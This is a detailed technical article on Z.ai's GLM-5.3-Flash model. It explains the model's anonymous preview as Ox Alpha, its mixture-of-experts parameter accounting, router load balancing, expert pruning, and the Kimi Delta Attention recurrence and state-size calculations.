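# GLM-5.3-Flash: Its Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Design and Native Multimodality

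## The release and the concepts behind the design

GLM-5.3-Flash is a large language model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, released on 26 August 2026. It accepts text, images and video and produces text. It has about 320 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and uses about 18 billion of them for each token. A token is a unit of text that the model reads or writes, usually a short piece of a word. Z.ai published the full set of parameters, called the weights, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run, alter or sell the model as long as they keep the licence notice with it. The company also sells access through its own programming interface (API). A prompt can be up to about a million tokens long, and an answer up to 131,072 (128K).

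Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, though SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) opened by calling it a release of code. Anyone with the weights can run the model and examine its design, but repeating the training would also require the training data and the training program. Z.ai's announcement on X, *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash*, links to the weights, the API and several of the company's own applications, but not to the training data or program.

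The model had already been in public use for six days under another name. On 20 August OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, listed a free model called Ox Alpha without naming its developer. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that runs in a terminal, offered it the same day. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026) gives the model's context window, the most tokens it can take into account at once, as 1,048,576.

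People immediately began guessing who had built the model, and SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026) describes the better attempts. A developer known as unclecode sent nine test probes to the service and compared the responses with those of known models. Six matched GLM-5.3, a larger model that Z.ai had released on 14 August, including all four probes that measured token counts. He added that matching fingerprints "prove shared infrastructure, not identity", and other testers suspected Xiaomi. The model was Z.ai's, and the company's documentation page, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, says that it ran the test to gather feedback and served all the traffic on Chinese AI chips. Users could reach the model through OpenRouter, where the advertised privacy terms said the provider kept prompts and answers, or through OpenCode, which promised that nobody would keep them.

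### Inside a transformer

Flash is a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, and most of its unusual features are changes to standard parts of that design.

A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 45 in Flash. The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token.

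Each layer has two working parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward network transforms each token's vector by itself.

For attention, the layer computes three shorter vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all the earlier ones, and uses the results to take a weighted average of the values. Slightly simplified from Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, the output for token $t$ is

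$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values and $d$ is the length of a query or key. The fraction on the right is a softmax, which turns arbitrary scores into positive weights that add up to one. If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, their weights come out at about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the output is mostly the first token's value with a little of the other two. A layer runs many of these calculations side by side, each with its own queries, and each such calculation is a head.

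Feed-forward networks process each token separately. They hold most of a large model's parameters, and most of Flash's savings in arithmetic come from them because nearly all of Flash's are mixtures of experts. A mixture of experts is a collection of small networks, only a few of which process each token.

Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer computes

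$$x' = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{FeedForward}(x')$$

so each part only adds a correction. This running sum is the residual path. Whatever a layer leaves alone reaches the next layer intact, and during training the error signal has a short way back to the early layers, which is a large part of why very deep stacks train at all.

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they don't change as the text grows. Serving software computes them once and stores them in the key-value (KV) cache. This splits the work into two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, many tokens in parallel, and fills the cache. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and for each new token an ordinary attention layer rereads its entire cache and then adds one entry.

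A long context adds work in both phases, but the work grows at different rates. In prefill the model compares each query with every earlier key, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. A prompt of 1,048,576 tokens needs about 550 billion comparisons per head in every layer. The cache grows in proportion to the length. Tan and colleagues give its size in bytes as $2BTL_{\rm KV}H_{\rm KV}d_hs$, where the 2 counts keys and values, $B$ is the number of texts in progress, $T$ the tokens in each, $L_{\rm KV}$ the layers that store a cache, $H_{\rm KV}$ the stored heads per layer, $d_h$ the width of a head and $s$ the bytes per number. In a hypothetical ordinary transformer with 45 layers, 8 stored heads per layer, each of width 128, and two bytes per number, the cache for one text of 1,048,576 tokens fills 180 GiB. That is more than most single accelerators can hold, and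 the hardware has to read all of it again for each token of the answer.

Flash uses linear attention in 34 of its 45 layers. These layers fold the earlier text into a running state of fixed size, so their memory use does not grow with the prompt. The other 11 layers use sparse attention, which reads only a selected subset of the earlier tokens but still keeps a cache that grows with the prompt. SiliconANGLE incorrectly reported that doubling a prompt normally quadruples the memory attention needs, and that linear attention reduces this to a doubling. In an ordinary transformer, doubling the prompt quadruples the attention computation during prefill but only doubles the cache. The error may come from older software that wrote out the full table of attention scores and so needed quadratic memory.

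### Base model and post-training

Companies train models like this in stages. The first and by far the largest is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, code and, for Flash, images. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of language and knowledge but mostly just continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then shapes it for use through worked examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to success on a task. *GLM-5* (2026), the developers' technical report on the first model of the series, describes a pre-training corpus of 27 trillion tokens, with code and reasoning early on, followed by a separate mid-training phase. For Flash, Z.ai reports a multimodal corpus of 30 trillion tokens.

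In the model card *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai states that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and owes every gain to post-training. Flash, despite the shared version number, "starts from a newly trained base model", according to Z.ai. The version numbers are therefore a little misleading, because a network's layout is normally set in the base model, and post-training adjusts its weights.

Developers often give names like "Flash" to smaller versions of a bigger model, made by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. A post about the release on the Korean PyTorch forum PyTorchKR (2026) says outright that Flash is not such a model. This is a fair reading of Z.ai's sentence, but it is a stronger claim than Z.ai made.

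The architecture partly supports Z.ai's claim that it trained Flash's base model from scratch. GLM-5.3 uses sparse attention throughout, while most of Flash's layers use linear attention and contain parameters with no counterpart in the larger model, so Z.ai could not have made Flash simply by removing layers from GLM-5.3. But the architecture alone does not prove the claim, because Tan and colleagues describe several methods that convert a finished model's attention layers to linear ones and then use distillation to recover lost performance. The claim therefore depends on Z.ai's word, which seems reasonable to accept given how specific it is. Even if the base model is new, Z.ai could have used answers from GLM-5.3 as post-training examples.

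### What there is to check the design against

Public knowledge of Flash comes from four kinds of material, and they are good for different things.

Z.ai's documentation and blog give the reasons for the design and the results the company wants to show. The documentation explains why the model mixes two kinds of attention, but it also promotes the model. For instance, it calls Flash the first open-source frontier model to combine sparse and linear attention, while Tan and colleagues list another open-weight model from the same month, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, that combines them too. Z.ai has edited the documentation since launch, adding variants such as a legal model, so anyone quoting it should note the date.

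Z.ai's model card on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, is the description that accompanies the weights. It lists the MIT licence and marks the weights as FP8, an 8-bit number format. A Hugging Face user, vcruz305, reproduces the card's text, including the sentence about the new base model and footnotes giving the benchmark settings.

The strongest evidence for the architecture is the configuration file and the weights. The configuration lists details such as the number and type of layers and the number of experts, and software builds the network from it. If an entry disagreed with the shape of the stored arrays, the model would normally fail to load. Converting the weights to another format also checks the layer list more thoroughly than any summary of the announcement does. vcruz305 converted the 16-bit version, 120 files totalling 598.52 GiB, for llama.cpp, a program for running models on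 one's own machine, and had to map each of 1,412 arrays in the language part to the new format. An existing conversion path for GLM-5.2 covered the 11 sparse-attention layers but dropped the other 34, so vcruz305 had to add those by hand.

Z.ai names four frameworks that can run Flash: SGLang, vLLM, TokenSpeed and KTransformers. Their code shows details that a list of sizes omits, such as the order of operations within a layer, but it doesn't show how Z.ai trained the model.

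No separate technical report on Flash appears to have come out by early December 2026. The model card asks readers to cite "our technical report", but the reference leads to *GLM-5*, which dates from February 2026, six months before Flash. *GLM-5* covers the family's general training pipeline, but it does not cover Flash's new base model, its image training or the mix of linear and sparse attention that Z.ai introduced to the series with Flash. Tan and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to 22 September, also rely on the model card and configuration for their entry on Flash. The composition of the 30-trillion-token corpus, the training schedule and the experiments behind the design choices therefore remain largely unknown outside the company.

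The main specifications are better supported. The researcher Raschka, in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, gives the same split of 34 and 11 layers as Tan and colleagues, along with four parallel residual streams. The counts of experts, vision blocks and drafting layers in the table come from vcruz305's conversion. The number of experts per token has the least direct sourcing. It comes from gmagazine's *Z.ai Releases GLM-5.3-Flash*, which cites the instructions for running the model in vLLM.

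| Item | GLM-5.3-Flash | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 320 billion in total, 18 billion active | all learned numbers, and those used for one token |
| Layers | 45 | the main stack that every token passes through |
| Linear-attention layers | 34, of the type Kimi Delta Attention | fixed-size running state in place of a growing cache |
| Sparse-attention layers | 11, following DeepSeek Sparse Attention | each query reads a selected subset of earlier tokens |
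| Experts | 288, of which 8 process each token, plus a shared expert | small feed-forward networks inside a layer |
| Residual streams | 4 | parallel versions of the residual path |
| Multi-token prediction | 1 extra layer | drafts future tokens for the main model to check |
| Vision encoder | 24 blocks | turns images and video frames into vectors |
| Input and output | text, images and video in; text out | the API also accepts files |
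| Context window | 1,048,576 tokens | the most the model can take into account at once |
| Longest answer | 131,072 tokens | the "128K" of Z.ai's documentation |
| Pre-training corpus | 30 trillion tokens, multimodal | Z.ai's figure |
| Published weights | 8-bit (FP8) and 16-bit (BF16) | MIT licence |

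## Counting the total and active parameters

Flash has about eighteen times as many total parameters as active ones, and nearly all of the difference is in its feed-forward networks. In 42 of the 45 layers, a router picks eight of the 288 experts for each token, and a shared expert also processes every token. The first three layers each have a single dense network, meaning that every token uses all of it.

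vLLM's guide to running the model, *zai-org/GLM-5.3-Flash*, lists 8 of 288 experts as active per token, and SGLang's guide gives the same figures. These guides are better evidence for the figure of eight than a news report.

### What happens to a token in one layer

An expert consists of three matrices. It takes the token's vector $x$, which has 4,096 numbers, and computes

$$E(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

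The gate and up matrices each turn the 4,096 numbers into 2,048. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. The expert then multiplies the two lists entry by entry (the $\odot$), so the gate controls how much of each entry gets through. The down matrix turns the result back into 4,096 numbers. Both widths appear in spele1100's notes on *GLM 5.3 Flash AWQ INT4*, a 4-bit conversion of the model.

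The router is much smaller, a single matrix with one row $r_i$ of 4,096 numbers for each expert. In the routing that the GLM-5 family uses, the layer computes

$$s_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-r_i \cdot x}}, \qquad T = \text{the 8 experts with the largest } s_i + b_i$$

$$g_i = \gamma\,\frac{s_i}{\sum_{j \in T} s_j}, \qquad y = E_{\text{shared}}(x) + \sum_{i \in T} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

The first formula is a sigmoid, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. It scores each expert independently, whereas a softmax would make the 288 scores add up to a fixed total. The layer then adds a bias $b_i$ to each score and selects the eight experts with the highest results. The bias affects only this selection. The weights $g_i$ come from the original scores, rescaled to add up to a constant $\gamma$. The layer adds the eight weighted outputs to the shared expert's output, which bypasses the router. Oakland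 University's *Mixture of Experts (GLM-5)*, an interactive teaching page, shows the same steps with eight experts instead of GLM-5's 256.

Suppose a toy layer picks two of its four experts. Their scores are 0.80, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.10, and their biases are 0, −0.05, +0.05 and 0. Adding the biases gives 0.80, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.10, so the layer picks the first and third experts, even though the second's original score was higher than the third's. The weights of the chosen experts come from their original scores, 0.80/1.35 and 0.55/1.35, or about 0.59 and 0.41. Multiplying by $\gamma = 2.5$, the value that SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists for GLM-5.2, gives 1.48 and 1.02.

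We know Flash keeps the bias because the developer OpenMOSE, who made a smaller version of the model by deleting experts, had to trim the score-correction bias array in every mixture-of-experts layer to match. The sigmoid, the rescaling and the value of $\gamma$ are less certain, because a different choice there would not change the shape of any stored array, but they are reasonable inferences. GLM-5.2 uses sigmoid scoring. vLLM's *glm4 moe*, the serving code for the earlier GLM-4 generation, also uses it and applies the same kind of bias. Raschka also describes Flash's experts as a scaled-down version of GLM-5.2's.

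### Keeping 288 experts busy

Without load balancing, a router tends to send too many tokens to a few experts. An expert that it happens to pick early in training trains on more tokens, improves, and is then picked even more often, while the others learn very little. Uneven use also wastes hardware. When experts are spread across accelerators, the others have to wait for the busiest one.

An older remedy is to add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective. This works, but it also pulls the weights away from what would predict the text best. The correction bias avoids most of that conflict. In the usual form of the method, the training software counts the tokens $c_i$ that each expert received in a step and then adjusts

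$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \cdot \text{sign}(\bar{c} - c_i)$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average count and $u$ a small constant. Overloaded experts become slightly harder to pick and neglected ones slightly easier. Since the bias has no effect on the weights $g_i$, an expert that gets in through its bias still contributes only as much as its own score warrants. The biases stay fixed once training ends.

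In *GLM 5.3 Flash REAP 250B A18B*, OpenMOSE measured how well this worked. Over 2.1 million tokens of chat and code, the model used all 12,096 experts (288 in each of 42 layers). Routing entropy was between 0.92 and 0.99 in every layer, on a scale where 1 means perfectly even use. With eight experts chosen per token in each layer, the average expert received about 58,000 tokens, and only 1.4% of experts received less than a tenth of that.

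Experts that are used equally often are still not interchangeable. OpenMOSE ranked them by how much each contributed to the layer's output, measured as the router's weight times the size of the expert's output, averaged over the tokens it processed. Two rankings, one from 8.4 million tokens of multilingual chat and the other from as many tokens of code, differed on about 27 of the 224 best experts in each layer. Deleting experts by the chat ranking alone removed most of the model's coding ability. A deeper cut to 208 experts by the code ranking left it able to program but not to speak Japanese. These are the developer's impressions from using the models, without benchmark scores, but the failures were obvious. Using eight times as much chat data changed only 8% of the selection.

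The 280 experts that a given token skips still contribute to the model's capabilities, so the total parameter count gives some indication of what the model can do.

### The total, part by part

An expert's three matrices each have 4,096 × 2,048 entries, so it has

$$3 \times 4{,}096 \times 2{,}048 = 25{,}165{,}824$$

parameters. The 288 experts of one layer have 7.25 billion, and 42 such layers have 304.4 billion.

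The converted weights confirm the expert width. LibertAI's *GLM-5.3-Flash · NVFP4*, another 4-bit conversion, has 37,152 routed-expert matrices with 311.65 billion parameters in total. Each matrix therefore has 8.39 million parameters, which matches 4,096 × 2,048. The matrices are enough for 43 layers of 288 experts, one layer and 7.25 billion parameters more than the main model's 42 mixture-of-experts layers. The extra set belongs to the drafting layer for multi-token prediction (MTP), for which LibertAI lists 864 expert entries, or three for each of 288 experts. A miniature test copy of the model on FriendliAI is consistent with this count. It keeps the MTP layer and the first four main layers, three of which are dense, and its 1,728 expert matrices make two sets of 864, one for the MTP layer and one for the remaining main layer.

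For the remaining parts, a third-party specification page, also titled *GLM-5.3-Flash*, gives a vocabulary of 154,880 tokens and a width of 12,288 for the dense networks. The shared expert must have the same shape as the routed ones, since serving software can pack them all into one buffer. Z.ai doesn't publish a breakdown of parameters by part, so the sums below are calculated from these dimensions and the sizes of the converted files.

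| Part | Calculation | Total (billions) | Active for one text token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts, 42 layers | 42 × 288 × 25.17 million; 8 of 288 active | 304.41 | 8.46 |
| Shared experts, 42 layers | 42 × 25.17 million | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Dense networks, 3 layers | 3 × 3 × 4,096 × 12,288 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Routers | 42 × 288 × 4,096 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Token vectors in and out | 2 × 154,880 × 4,096 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
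| Attention, residual mixing and small parts | what remains | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| MTP layer | 288 more experts, plus its own attention | 7.4 | – |
| Vision encoder | half the bytes of its 16-bit file | 0.56 | – |
| Sum | | 321.3 | 17.4 |

The token vectors count twice because the model stores separate tables for its input and output. The figure for the MTP layer comes from OpenMOSE's smaller model, which has 250.5 billion parameters without that layer and 257.9 billion with it. The figure for the vision encoder comes from the size of the separate file vcruz305 made for it, at two bytes per parameter.

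The total in the table necessarily matches the size of the checkpoint (the published set of weights), because the attention figure is whatever remains after subtracting everything else. That remainder is 6.1 billion parameters, or about 136 million for each of the 45 layers, which is plausible. The specification page lists 64 attention heads of width 128, and a linear-attention layer with those dimensions needs four large matrices of 4,096 × 8,192, one each for queries, keys, values and output, with 134 million parameters in total. This is only a rough check because the sparse-attention layers have a different layout, but a wrong expert width or number of layers would have changed the remainder by billions.

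Routed experts, including those in the MTP layer, make up 97% of the model. People who shrink Flash therefore concentrate on these experts and can leave everything else at full precision, as LibertAI did.

### The active count

A text token uses nine experts in each of 42 layers, for a total of 9.5 billion parameters. The other 7.9 billion or so active parameters, mostly in attention, are the same for every token regardless of which experts the router picks. Nearly half of Flash's active parameters are therefore outside the experts, although they make up less than 3% of the whole model. If the router picked four experts instead of eight, the active count would fall by only about a quarter, from 17.4 billion to 13.2 billion.

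Z.ai's figure is 18 billion, and the small gap depends on which parameters one counts. Strictly, a token looks up only one row of the input table, and leaving out the rest brings the count down to 16.8 billion. Adding one pass through the MTP layer brings it up to about 17.8 billion. Also adding the vision encoder, which runs only when the prompt contains images or video, gives about 18.3 billion. Z.ai doesn't explain in the model card which of these it counted. Any of them is close enough to 18 billion for estimating speed or cost.

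### Why the published totals differ

Z.ai rounds the total to 320 billion parameters. *GLM-5.3-Flash · ROCm/RDNA4 serving overlay & quantization recipe*, a guide to running the model on AMD graphics cards, gives the most exact total, 321,342,220,638, which it calculates from the shapes of all the stored arrays. vLLM gives both numbers on the same page, while TechNode and most of the press repeat Z.ai's figure.

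LibertAI's two groups, 311.65 billion parameters in routed experts and 9.67 billion elsewhere, add up to about 20 million less than the exact total. The exact total probably includes the scale factors of the 8-bit format. The format stores one for each block of 128 × 128 weights, so 320 billion weights need about 20 million of them. The 16-bit version of the same model doesn't need these scale factors.

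Earlier models in this family also show a gap between the headline and checkpoint parameter counts. SemiAnalysis counts 753 billion parameters in the GLM-5.2 checkpoint, while Z.ai's headline for GLM-5, which has the same basic architecture, is 744 billion. The 9 billion difference roughly equals the size of the experts in one MTP layer of that architecture, so Z.ai probably left the layer out of the headline count. It can't have done the same for Flash, whose total without the MTP layer is just under 314 billion.

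Some other published figures are mislabelled. The third-party specification page gives 313.3 billion as the "active parameters" and 17.3 billion as the "total expert parameters", but the first figure fits the language model without its MTP layer and vision encoder, and the second fits the active count. Hugging Face displays a size of 165 billion for LibertAI's conversion, about half the full count, because the conversion packs two 4-bit weights into each stored byte. Half of 311.65 billion plus the untouched 9.67 billion gives 165.5 billion.

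Global Times, LatePost and China.org.cn put the total at 300 billion. They appear to have rounded 321 billion to the nearest hundred billion, since no natural subset of the model's parameters adds up to 300 billion. The model has 313 billion parameters without the vision encoder and the MTP layer, and the routed experts of the 42 main layers alone exceed 300 billion. Nothing suggests that the figure refers to a different version of the model. For planning hardware, the relevant total is 321 billion.

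### What sparsity saves

Using so few experts for each token, which engineers call sparsity, mainly saves arithmetic. Multiplying a vector by a matrix takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Flash therefore needs about 34 billion operations to process a token of text, not counting those used to compare it with earlier tokens. A dense model with the same total number of parameters would need about 625 billion. It would also have needed far more computation to train on a corpus of 30 trillion tokens.

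Using only some of the experts for each token does not reduce storage. The router chooses experts at every layer only when the token arrives there, so the experts a token will need can't be predicted, and all of them must stay in quickly accessible memory. vLLM's figure for the 8-bit weights is about 306 GiB, as expected for a model with 321 billion parameters. A dense model with 18 billion parameters would need about 17 GiB at the same precision.

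OpenMOSE's smaller model keeps 228 of the 288 experts in each layer, chosen for their importance to either chat or code. This cuts the total parameter count by about a fifth, but the router still picks eight experts per token, so the arithmetic per token stays the same. Removing the experts does reduce quality. On unseen text, the smaller model's most likely next token matched the original's 86% of the time, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 2.8% higher. OpenMOSE warns that such small differences add up over a long answer.

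Reading the weights is a separate cost from storing them, and here the saving depends on how many tokens the model processes at once. During decode, the hardware usually spends more time fetching weights from memory than calculating with them. For one user, each new token requires only the weights of the experts it uses. A server, however, handles many users together in a batch, and their tokens need different experts. If each token picked its eight experts evenly and independently, a batch of $n$ tokens would touch on average

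$$288\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{35}{36}\right)^n\right)$$

different experts in a layer, because any one expert has a 35 in 36 chance of being skipped by a given token.

| Tokens in the batch | Experts touched per layer | Share of 288 | Tokens per touched expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3% | 1.0 |
| 8 | 58 | 20% | 1.1 |
| 32 | 171 | 59% | 1.5 |
| 64 | 241 | 84% | 2.1 |
| 128 | 280 | 97% | 3.7 |
| 256 | 288 | almost 100% | 7.1 |

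A batch of about 25 tokens is enough to use half the experts. Real batches should use somewhat fewer experts than the table suggests, because the experts specialise and tokens from similar texts tend to be routed to the same ones. But OpenMOSE measured nearly even use of the experts, which suggests that the formula is fairly accurate for a server with varied traffic.

A batch of 64 thus makes the hardware read about 260 billion parameters in each step, while a dense model with Flash's active size would read 17 billion. Batching is still more efficient than serving the 64 users one after another, because the hardware reads about 4 billion parameters per token instead of 17 billion. However, each fetched expert processes only about two tokens, which leaves most of the accelerator's arithmetic units idle. A server would need a batch of 3,600 tokens to give every expert 100 tokens.

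Prefill reaches such numbers easily, since a prompt of 8,192 tokens gives each expert about 228 tokens. Decode reaches them only when a great many users are served at once. One way to serve that many is to spread the experts over several accelerators and send each token to the accelerators that hold its experts. vLLM tested a version of this on eight Nvidia H200s, using special code that runs the routed and shared experts together. This produced 22 to 44% more output per second than vLLM's default code for the experts.

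## How the 34 linear-attention layers work

In an ordinary attention layer, the work for each new token grows with the length of the text. Flash's 34 linear-attention layers do no more work for the millionth token than for the thousandth. They use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, developed for its own model and described in *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

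### Replacing the cache with a matrix

The softmax is what forces an ordinary layer to keep every key. The weight of token $i$ depends on $\exp(q_t \cdot k_i)$, and no matrix of finite size can summarise a sum of such terms before the query is known. Linear attention drops the exponential and uses the plain product as the weight:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} (q_t \cdot k_i)\, v_i = \Big(\sum_{i \le t} k_i v_i^\top\Big)^{\!\top} q_t$$

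Both forms give the same output, but the one on the right combines the keys and values before the query comes in. Each $k_i v_i^\top$ is a matrix whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the $a$-th number of the key times the $b$-th number of the value. If $S_t$ is the sum of these matrices so far, the layer only needs

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

The layer adds one matrix for each token and can then discard the key and the value. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues published this method in *Transformers are RNNs* (2020). A recurrent neural network (RNN) is an older kind of network that carries a fixed-size state from one token to the next.

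### Correcting what the state already holds

The additive update never removes anything from the state. If a key appears again with a new value, the state returns the sum of the old and new values. Over a long text, the old values accumulate and interfere with each other.

The delta rule looks up the key before writing. The state's current answer for $k_t$ is $S_{t-1}^\top k_t$, and the layer writes only the difference between that and the new value:

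$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t\big(v_t - S_{t-1}^\top k_t\big)^\top = \big(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\big) S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, and $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction to apply. The update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert S^\top k_t - v_t \rVert^2$, with $\beta_t$ as the step size. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber applied the rule to linear attention in 2021.

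A state with two rows and two columns is enough to see it work. Starting from zero with $\beta = 1$, the layer stores the value $(3, 1)$ under the key $(1, 0)$ and the value $(2, 2)$ under the key $(0, 1)$. Then the key $(1, 0)$ comes up again with the value $(5, 0)$. The state already returns $(3, 1)$ for that key, so the layer writes the difference, $(2, -1)$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

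The key $(1, 0)$ now returns $(5, 0)$, and the other key still returns $(2, 2)$. The additive update would have returned $(8, 1)$ for the first key, which matches neither value stored under it. With $\beta = 0.5$, the delta rule would have returned $(4, 0.5)$, halfway between the old and new values.

### Letting each channel fade

The delta rule removes old content only when the same key, or a similar one, comes up again. A value whose key never recurs would stay in the state indefinitely. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2025) therefore added a gate in their Gated DeltaNet: before each write, the layer multiplies the whole state by a number $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1. KDA has a separate number for each row of the state, which gives the full recurrence:

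$$S_t = \big(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\big)\,\text{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

| Symbol | Size per head in Flash | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $S_t$ | 128 × 128 | the state after token $t$ |
| $k_t$ | 128 | the key, scaled to length 1 |
| $v_t$ | 128 | the value to store under that key |
| $q_t$ | 128 | the query that reads the state, also of length 1 |
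| $\alpha_t$ | 128, each from 0 to 1 | how much of each row survives this token |
| $\text{Diag}(\alpha_t)$ | 128 × 128 | a matrix with $\alpha_t$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere |
| $\beta_t$ | 1, from 0 to 1 | the strength of the correction |
| $o_t$ | 128 | the head's output |

For each token, the layer fades the rows, looks up the key in the faded state, writes the correction and reads the result with the query. If $\alpha_t$ had been $(1, 0.5)$ at the last write in the example, the second row would have faded to $(1, 1)$ and the first would have taken its new value in full. Gated DeltaNet can only fade both rows by the same factor.

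A row with $\alpha = 0.99$ at every token loses half its content in 69 tokens, while one with $\alpha = 0.9999$ takes about 6,900. The layer computes $\alpha_t$ from the current token, so it can keep a row's content through one passage and clear it at the next. Fading also makes the state depend on token order. Because Flash's sparse layers have no position encoding, the linear layers supply most of its information about word order.

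Moonshot's tests give some evidence for both refinements. Zhang and colleagues trained tiny two-layer models to reverse a random sequence, recall values by key and keep track of 64 separate stacks. KDA was the most accurate on all three tasks at lengths up to 2,048 tokens. Mamba2, which fades its state but has no delta rule, failed all three. The team also trained three larger models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. On long-context tests, the model with KDA averaged 54.5, the one with full attention throughout averaged 52.2, and the one with Gated DeltaNet averaged 51.2.

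KDA still uses one key both to erase and to write, and *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes that the single number $\beta_t$ controls the whole correction. Several 2026 methods relax these constraints. *The Query Knows What to Forget* (2026), for instance, lets the layer erase in a second direction.

### From the recurrence to a working layer

Moonshot's version computes queries, keys and values with one large matrix each, as in ordinary attention, and then passes each through a short convolution. The convolution combines each channel's values over the last few tokens, typically four including the current one, which helps with very local patterns such as words split into several tokens. The fade factors come from two thin matrices that reduce the token's vector to 128 numbers and then expand it. A similar pair computes a gate that scales each number of the state's output before the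 final matrix. In Moonshot's small-scale tests, removing the convolution raised perplexity on held-out text from 5.65 to 5.70, and removing the output gate raised it to 5.67.

Flash has all of these parts. vcruz305's *GLM-5.3-Flash-GGUF* maps arrays for separate query, key and value convolutions and for the two pairs of gate matrices. Array names in a Hugging Face discussion show the same gates in the first layer. During compression, 68 gate arrays needed a different number format because their rows have only 128 entries. That count matches two arrays for each of the 34 linear-attention layers.

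Each layer computes its gates with two thin matrices. The first reduces 4,096 numbers to 128, and the second expands those to 8,192, one fade factor for each row in 64 heads. Together they use about 1.6 million parameters per layer, compared with 33.6 million for a single full matrix.

Running the recurrence one token at a time would make prefill very slow, so Zhang and colleagues cut the prompt into chunks. Within a chunk, they rearrange the algebra to replace the separate updates with a few large matrix multiplications, and only the state passes from one chunk to the next. The rearranged formulas divide by accumulated fade factors, which can be tiny and cause rounding errors. Using the same key to erase and to write reduces the number of numerically sensitive steps and makes the code about twice as fast as code for the more general recurrence. Flash's configuration also has a lower-bound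 setting for KDA, which probably limits how small the fade factors can get, for the same reason. SGLang warns operators not to change it.

Each head needs roughly 115,000 operations per token to fade, correct and read its state. An ordinary head of the same width needs about 512 for each earlier token, so the linear head does less arithmetic beyond about 224 tokens. The gain in actual speed starts at much longer lengths. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) reports a throughput advantage starting at about 8,000 tokens. In prefill, Moonshot's hybrid was about as fast as full attention up to 16,000 tokens and 2.9 times as fast at a million. In decode at a million tokens, it was 6.3 times as fast when the memory it saved was used for larger batches, but only about 2.2 times as fast with one text at a time.

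### The size of the state

Since the state never grows, one multiplication gives its size for a whole conversation. With the 64 heads of width 128 from the third-party specification page, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, and four bytes per number, the 34 layers need

$$34 \times 64 \times 128 \times 128 \times 4 \text{ bytes} = 142{,}606{,}336 \text{ bytes} = 136 \text{ MiB}$$

whether the conversation has ten tokens or a million. The hypothetical transformer described earlier, with 8 stored heads per layer, would need 136 GiB for the same number of layers at the full context length, or 1,024 times as much. For texts shorter than 1,024 tokens, however, its cache would be the smaller of the two.

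A measurement supports the calculation. HelixML, a company that is building a platform for AI agents, ran a 4-bit conversion of Flash on four Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 cards. According to HelixML's *GLM-5.3-Flash on RTX PRO 6000, Part 1* (2026), the software set aside about 18.7 GiB on each card for KDA states and divided the space into 543 slots. Each slot is spread over all four cards, so it takes

$$\frac{4 \times 18.7 \times 1{,}024}{543} \approx 141 \text{ MiB}$$

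The convolutions account for the extra 5 MiB. To process the next token, they need the last few inputs for queries, keys and values, each with 8,192 numbers per token. If they span four tokens and store the inputs for the three earlier ones at two bytes per number, this adds 4.8 MiB over 34 layers. The total is then 140.8 MiB, which gives a predicted 18.66 GiB per card, matching HelixML's rounded figure.

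LibertAI's notes on running the model on two GPUs imply the same state size. They give about 633 MB for nine states, which is how many a single request needs when a separate drafting model proposes eight tokens at a time. If that figure covers one GPU's half of each state, a full state takes about 141 MB.

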